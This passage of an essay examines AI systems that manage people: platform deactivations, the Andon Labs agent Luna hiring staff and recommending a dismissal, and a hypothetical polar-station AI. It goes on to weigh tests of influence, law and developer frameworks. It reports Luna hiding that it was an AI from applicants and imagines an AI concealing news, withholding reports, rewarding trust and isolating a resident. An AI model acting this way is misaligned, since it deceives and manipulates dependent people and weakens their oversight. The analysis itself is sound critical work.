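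The lack of an effective appeal seems to be the hardest complaint to answer. An interviewee in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* said that platforms sometimes deactivate workers without explanation, occasionally permanently, and that some had deactivated workers after they complained or protested. One person's account can't establish why the platforms acted. But workers who hear such a story may keep quiet whether or not it is true, and unexplained deactivations make it more believable.

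Workers have found some ways to resist, all of which depend on channels that the employer doesn't control. Drivers post their deactivation notices on Reddit, where others can compare them. *FareShare* presents a tool that helps labour organisers estimate a driver's lost wages and contest the deactivation. *OpenCourier* proposes software for community-owned delivery platforms, which would give couriers somewhere else to work.

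### AI agents that hire and supervise

The software on most platforms has a narrower role than a manager, who can write a handbook or interview an applicant. In 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, gave more of a manager's job to Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes.

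Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that saying so in the advertisement would probably deter good candidates. This looks like manipulation on the hidden-influence and trickery accounts, because Luna withheld a fact that it expected to change people's decisions.

In July, one of the workers lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs described this as the first known case of an AI boss firing a human, but according to the logs, the decision was less independent than that suggests. Luna had written a policy that three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, but it then lost track of the policy and excused the lateness each time. When the company told it to search its memory, Luna found the handbook and proposed a verbal warning.

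An Andon Labs staff member then told Luna that people had already spoken to the worker about the lateness, and asked it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Lukas Petersson, who runs the company, admitted that this was a leading question, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026). Luna recommended dismissal only after being asked this question. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

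Andon Labs therefore held final authority. It legally employed the shop's staff and guaranteed their pay, and Petersson said the company would have stepped in if a decision had been illegal or unethical. Reports differ on some details. The Next Web reported that Luna had been giving warnings and arranging training for months, but Luna's message, as quoted by Mint, mentions no earlier formal step on file.

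The order of events matters when judging human review as a safeguard. In this case, a person hinted at the result, the AI recommended it, and people then approved the recommendation. An employer could use the same sequence to present its own wish as an impartial judgment by software. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other AI models and concluded that the most advanced ones would have made the same recommendation. If the replays included the leading question, they may mainly show that such a question can steer these models.

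Luna was usually a lenient manager, but it could be strict. When a worker alone in the shop said they were going out, Luna replied, "STOP, please do not leave," and told them to turn back if they had already gone. It then recorded, from the door camera, that the shop was open and empty, and called this a significant performance issue. Luna could not keep the worker inside, but its record might later get them fired.

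The shop also came to depend on Luna in ways nobody seems to have intended. When two doctors visited in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't sell them anything because she or he had no authority to take payment. A human manager who was away for an afternoon would probably have left someone able to make sales.

Andon Labs runs a similar café in Stockholm. According to the company, an agent called Mona obtained the permits, posted the job advertisements, held the interviews and chose which baristas to hire (Euronews, 2026). *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the café passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities, and that Petersson says his businesses have no human decision-makers. The San Francisco logs are a good reason to doubt that description. Both cases also come from one company, whose purpose is to test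 and publicise what AI agents can do.

### Control of conduct and control of belief

In Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, Felix Carson, who still worked at the shop after the dismissal, said of being managed by an AI, "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work." He also said he hoped AI managers wouldn't become common. He resembles the American prisoners in Korea who cooperated with their captors without changing their politics, although he was free to leave and to criticise his boss to a reporter.

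Managed workplaces best show how software can change what people do without persuading them of anything. It can get them to take jobs they would rather refuse and to stay at work longer than they planned. It can probably also change what they believe about the work, such as how much demand there is or how good their colleagues are, because it supplies most of the evidence. It has much less control over their other beliefs, since a courier, for example, also goes home, reads the news and hears from friends who think the app is cheating her.

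Her loyalties are also harder for the software to influence. It can keep her from meeting other couriers at work, but it can't decide whom she eats with or give her a false impression of her sister. Workers in some jobs would have less of this protection. On a ship or at a remote mine, the employer may also provide the beds, the meals and the internet connection. If one system ran all of these as well as the rota, a worker with a falling score might have to complain through that system and keep living under it until they could leave.

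## Standards for influence over people who depend on an AI

A worker who can complain about a system only through that system needs someone independent to hear her, and that person needs a standard to judge by. A system that sets the heat, the rota and the order of the news influences people whatever it does, so the standard can't forbid all influence. Defenders of steering people for their own good have mostly had governments and doctors in mind, but many of their arguments also apply to an AI.

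### The case for benign steering

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a competent adult's own good is never a sufficient reason to force her to do anything. He made exceptions for children and for people temporarily unable to reflect, such as the delirious. He also thought a passer-by could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge was only risky and there was time to speak, Mill thought the passer-by should warn the man and let him choose.

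By this standard, the station AI could lock the outer door on a resident confused by hypothermia. It could also keep the door locked for the few seconds it takes to tell a technician that the wind has risen. If she still wants to go out, the AI would need a different reason to stop her, such as the danger to her rescuers.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler defend gentler methods, which they call nudges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these as subtle, non-coercive influences introduced deliberately to get people to make better choices. For example, there is some evidence that more patients choose an operation when they hear that 90 percent survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die from it. A surgeon has to describe the risk somehow, and even one who gives both figures has to give one first. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that people who can't avoid arranging choices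 should arrange them to make the choosers better off by their own standards, and should leave the other options open and easy to take. The station AI can't avoid arranging choices either, since it has to start each bedroom at some temperature and list some dish first on the menu.

Emergencies are the easiest cases. If the generator room were on fire, few residents would object to an AI that sent them to the right exit without explaining why.

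### Replies from autonomy and domination

The fact that an AI can't avoid influencing people doesn't by itself justify steering them, as the example of the man bumping his rival off the underground train showed. The AI has to set some starting temperature, but it doesn't have to choose one with a result in mind. It could ask each resident on arrival what they prefer, or let the crew vote. A hospital could vary which figure patients hear first. Where such methods work, anyone who steers people instead is choosing to do so and needs a reason.

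Mill also argued that people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do. This objection is weaker against an AI that reads everyone's messages than against a government, but his argument that people's judgment improves only with use still applies. A crew whose AI had kept them from making any mistakes since February would be badly prepared if the AI broke down in August.

Republicans would object even to good nudges if the AI could replace them with bad ones at will, just as they object to the kindly master. Nudges are also harder to refuse when they all come from one source. Ignoring a cafeteria's display is easy, but it is tiring to spend all day resisting a system that controls the menu, rota, news and heating. Sunstein uses "sludge" to mean discouraging people from doing something by deliberately making it harder than it needs to be. For example, an AI could discourage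 complaints without forbidding them by requiring a form with forty questions.

An AI that may act without explanation whenever there is danger can give itself permission to do so if it also controls the instruments that detect danger. The crew could let it act first but require it to explain itself afterwards, and make its emergency powers lapse after a few hours unless the station leader renews them. To check whether the danger is real, she would need a gauge that the AI doesn't control.

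There is therefore a good case for benign steering when it is brief, easy to refuse, or aimed at something the person already wants, but that case doesn't justify giving an AI a general licence to manage people. Mill's exceptions show the danger, because he extended them from children to whole societies he considered backward. An AI could similarly conclude that its residents weren't ready to decide for themselves.

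### Five tests and how each one fails

People have proposed several tests for telling acceptable from unacceptable influence. Five are useful at the station, but each misses some clearly wrong influence when used alone.

**Disclosure** is a test of whether the AI could tell people what it was doing and still get the same effect. Thaler and Sunstein use a version from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. The AI fails this test when it withholds four reports of breakdowns before a vote. The bots that helped people cut links with defectors pass, because cooperation improved even in groups that knew about the bots. But threats also pass, because a threat like "vote yes or your room goes cold" works only if the plumber hears it.

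People also need time to use what they learn from disclosure. In *Manipulation*, Stahl (2023) argues that people who understood how AI shapes their decisions could consciously accept or reject its influence, but that even experts couldn't follow up every AI decision that affects them. He also describes Mark Coeckelbergh's comparison of AI to a theatre director, who sets the stage and so determines what can happen in the play. Residents can't ask about options they don't know exist.

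By the **endorsement** standard, influence is acceptable if the person would approve of it afterwards. This allows for influence that people welcome only in hindsight, such as when Diana is glad that her AI trainer nudged her into exercise. But the influence may produce the approval. The glaciologist who comes to prefer films could learn exactly how the AI put her off cards and still be pleased, because she now judges by the tastes it gave her. Asking her in advance avoids this problem, but she may not be able to imagine the change. Asking her the following spring, after some months at home, would probably give a more reliable answer than asking her in August, though home would have influenced her too.

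**Reversal** is the test of whether an influence's effects can be undone. A temperature setting is much easier to undo than a ruined friendship. But a reversible act can have a permanent result. For example, the AI could seat the plumber with four supporters for one dinner and move him back the next day, after he had voted. Much good influence is also irreversible, such as teaching someone to read. The test is therefore more useful for deciding how much justification to demand beforehand than for deciding whether an act is wrong.

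**Appeal** means that people can contest the influence before someone independent. An appeal is of little use if the resident doesn't know that anything has happened, or if the person hearing it sees only the AI's records. The reviewer may also not be independent. At the shop in San Francisco, the company that approved the dismissal had also prompted it. Stahl suggests giving critical outside groups, such as Privacy International, access to AI systems, and creating a regulator with the power to inspect them. The polar programme could similarly send a copy of the AI's logs to an engineer who doesn't work for its operator.

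**Exit** means that people can leave or do without the AI without undue hardship. It is the only one of the five standards that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the AI. But a fraud victim can usually leave too, and stays because she believes the fraudster. Exit can also hide a problem. If everyone who disliked the AI went home in November and didn't return, the next crew would complain less even though the AI hadn't improved.

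The tests work better together because they have different weaknesses. The threat about the cold room passes disclosure but fails exit, and the fraudster passes exit but fails disclosure. An act can still pass all five tests and be unfair to someone else. Suppose the AI openly helps five friends start a card club that excludes the astronomer. The friends know what it did, approve of it, and can undo it, appeal against it or quit. But the astronomer has lost her dinner company, although the AI never tried to change her mind. The tests should therefore cover everyone an act affects, including people the AI didn't set out to influence.

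### Three acts at the station

Suppose that in July the AI learns the November plane may come three weeks late, and it hides the news to prevent panic. The same month, the cook and the doctor have a shouting match, and the AI tells them it will put them on different shifts for ten days. It also starts giving shift-lead posts and early news to residents who follow its advice without asking questions.

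| Test | Hiding the delay | Separating the cook and the doctor | Promoting those who trust the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it work if disclosed? | No | Yes | Yes, as an incentive |
| Would people endorse it later? | They would probably disagree | Probably | Those promoted would |
| Can it be reversed? | Not the lost time | Yes, if it stays short | Titles can, resentment may not |
| Is there an independent appeal? | Only if someone finds out | Yes, to the station leader | Weak, if shift leads hear complaints |
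| Is there exit? | No | Yes, by swapping shifts | No |

Hiding the delay for more than a few hours is hard to justify. Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for decades, found that panic was rare and that people mostly helped one another, so the AI would need more than a general fear of panic to justify hiding the news. The crew also need to know in time for the cook to stretch the flour and the doctor to ration medicines. Withholding the news briefly is easier to defend. The AI could tell the leader and the doctor immediately and everyone else by the evening, along with a plan for the food. The crew could approve this policy in February. That would partly solve the problem of disclosure, because they would know that the AI sometimes delays bad news, though not when.

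Separating the cook and the doctor seems acceptable as long as the AI tells them and sets an end date. If the separation lasted a month, the others would eat with only one of them and might begin to take sides, as the boys at Sherif's summer camp formed separate loyalties while the staff kept them apart. The leader should also ask what the quarrel was about. If they were arguing over whether to keep the AI, the AI would be separating two people who needed to compare what they knew about it.

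Promoting people for trusting the AI is the least defensible of the three. The best argument for it is that trusting residents respond faster to alarms, which could save lives, but the AI could instead promote people for responding quickly, even if they are sceptical of it. Rewarding trust itself encourages people to stop checking the AI, so its mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. It also makes trust harder to interpret, because residents who want a promotion have a reason to fake it.

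### Guardians, doctors and trustees

The law already regulates some people who have power over those who depend on them, such as guardians, who make decisions for people who can't make their own. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires decision-makers to presume that an adult is competent, consider the person's wishes, and look for less restrictive options. Guardianship suits the resident with hypothermia, but it would be a bad model for the rest of the crew because it would treat competent adults as if they couldn't run their own lives.

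A doctor knows more than her patient but generally needs his consent to treat him. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a treatment. The court allowed a limited exception when a doctor reasonably believes that telling the patient would seriously harm his health. An AI under a similar duty couldn't hide the plane's delay merely to keep the crew calm. But a patient can usually refuse treatment or get a second opinion. A doctor also treats one patient at a time, so her duties offer little guidance when helping the cook would leave the plumber worse off.

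Trustees manage property for other people, often a group. They must be loyal to the beneficiaries, avoid unauthorised profits, treat beneficiaries even-handedly and keep accounts. These duties suit an AI that manages the fuel, the food and the rota, and even-handedness would rule out rewarding people for trusting it. But trustees can make many decisions without the beneficiaries' consent, and trust law has little to do with friendships or beliefs.

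The AI's duties could therefore depend on what it is doing. It could act like a trustee when it allocates supplies and shifts, like a doctor when it handles information, and like a guardian only when someone temporarily can't decide. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed related duties for companies that hold people's data, which he calls "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen object that such companies also owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when the companies use the data against the people it describes. The station AI's operator could have a similar conflict of interest if its contract depended on keeping complaints low.

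These duties are harder to enforce against an AI than against a person. Courts can remove guardians and trustees or order them to repay money, and a medical regulator can end a doctor's career. An AI has no licence or savings to lose. The duties would have to bind the developer and the polar programme, and someone would need the power to change the AI's instructions during the winter. A court could award the crew compensation the following year, but that would not protect them while they were there.

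### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans selling, supplying or using an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if two further conditions hold. The techniques must aim at, or result in, people making a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". That decision must also cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and that amendments from the European Parliament led to the wider wording.

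The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* settle some of the philosophers' disputes for legal purposes. The ban on manipulative AI can apply when people notice the influence but can't resist it, so manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. It can also apply when nobody intended the manipulation, for example because the system learned it from human feedback. The Commission says the ban shouldn't apply if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken proper precautions.

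Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the system doesn't have to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt may count, so a courier who owes money might be protected. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it. Sixteen employed adults stuck at a polar station would probably not qualify either, although they depend on the AI far more than most people with debts.

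The harm threshold leaves many practices outside the ban. The Commission considers how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. That result is reasonable if harm is what matters, but the users still haven't chosen how the chatbot influences them. In another example, a language-learning system uses subliminal techniques openly and with users' consent, and the Commission doesn't consider it manipulative.

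If the AI at the station hid the plane's delay, it might break the law if the crew went hungry, but probably not if they only ate plain rice for three weeks. Withholding the four breakdown reports would also be hard to challenge unless the vote led to physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission mentions wider harm to society, but mainly as something that can add to these harms.

Article 5(1)(c), on social scoring, may be more relevant to hierarchy. It bans AI that evaluates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate, or in an unrelated context. The harm doesn't have to be significant. If the AI scored residents on how much they trusted it and gave low scorers colder rooms, this rule might apply even though the ban on manipulation didn't.

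Anyone can complain to a national authority, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are severe. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments that came into force in July 2026, the EU withdrew nothing that already applied, but it delayed some duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Those systems include many that assign work or judge workers' performance, so the duties most relevant to the station's rota won't apply until December 2027.

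### Rules on platform work and companion services

The EU directive on platform work (2024/2831) is narrower but gives people more ways to respond. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must explain their automated systems to workers, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it and protection from punishment for doing so. This might keep some reviewers from simply approving whatever the software decides.

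The directive also bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or to predict whether they will exercise rights such as collective bargaining. Platforms must give workers a private way to contact one another and must not monitor it. These rules apply without proof of significant harm, but they cover only digital labour platforms, so a platform courier would have protections that a station's crew, or most warehouse workers, would not.

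China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 2, as translated in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), applies them to services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction. Xinhua (2026) reports that platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises, limit excessive use and give users full control of their personal data. These duties address dependence more directly than the EU's ban on manipulation because companies must act before anyone proves that their services caused harm.

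The rules also have drawbacks. A service has to monitor people's feelings to detect distress, which gives it information it could use to influence them. The rules also would not cover an AI that controlled the heat and the rota without acting like a companion. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for imprecise definitions, uncertainty about which companies they bind, and an overly simple way of identifying vulnerable people. They propose taking users' mental condition into account and separating the duties of direct and indirect providers.

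Another Chinese measure might cover more of the station AI's work. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion* describes ethics rules from March 2026 that require organisations doing ethically risky AI work to set up ethics committees. Some high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its AI model Claude tells it to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, and accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. These are versions of the disclosure and endorsement tests, so they have similar weaknesses. The constitution also tells Claude not to manipulate users against their own interests, even if the business deploying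 it asks it to.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells a model not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It says steering can include selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts, so it addresses the AI's choice of ten favourable reports more directly than a rule against lying would. It also tells the model to support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

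The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability. The company looks for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to its other policies. A threshold of severe, large-scale harm is suitable for deciding when a model needs exceptional safeguards, but harm to sixteen people at a polar station would fall far below it.

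Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but say that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary. A company can usually change its framework without asking the people who depend on its model. Outsiders can't easily check whether the model follows the framework, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. The European Commission says that a system which behaves well only during tests may break the law, but only if significant harm is likely.

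### Gaps in the rules

Most of these rules deal with what an AI does to one person's decision. The EU's ban on manipulation mentions groups, but an authority would still have to find a distorted decision and significant harm. Suppose the AI gives each of fifteen residents slightly less time with the plumber. None of them makes a worse decision or suffers much, but by August the plumber has no allies. An investigator who examined the residents one at a time would find almost nothing, because the harm is in how the whole group has changed.

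Different laws also govern different powers of the AI. Employment rules could cover the rota, data protection law could cover the messages, and rules on AI companions could cover the conversations. No single rule limits how many of these powers one system may hold, even though a resident who could safely ignore an AI that controlled only her news might not dare to ignore one that also controlled her heating.

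The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could include an AI that ran a barracks or a warship. People in such places often can't resign at short notice, and they may depend on their superiors for food and contact with home.

The most useful idea for protecting a group is the private channel in the platform-work directive. The station's crew could ask for something similar, such as a radio or notice board that the AI can't monitor. They could use it to find out who had stopped talking to the plumber, and whether anyone had done so on purpose.
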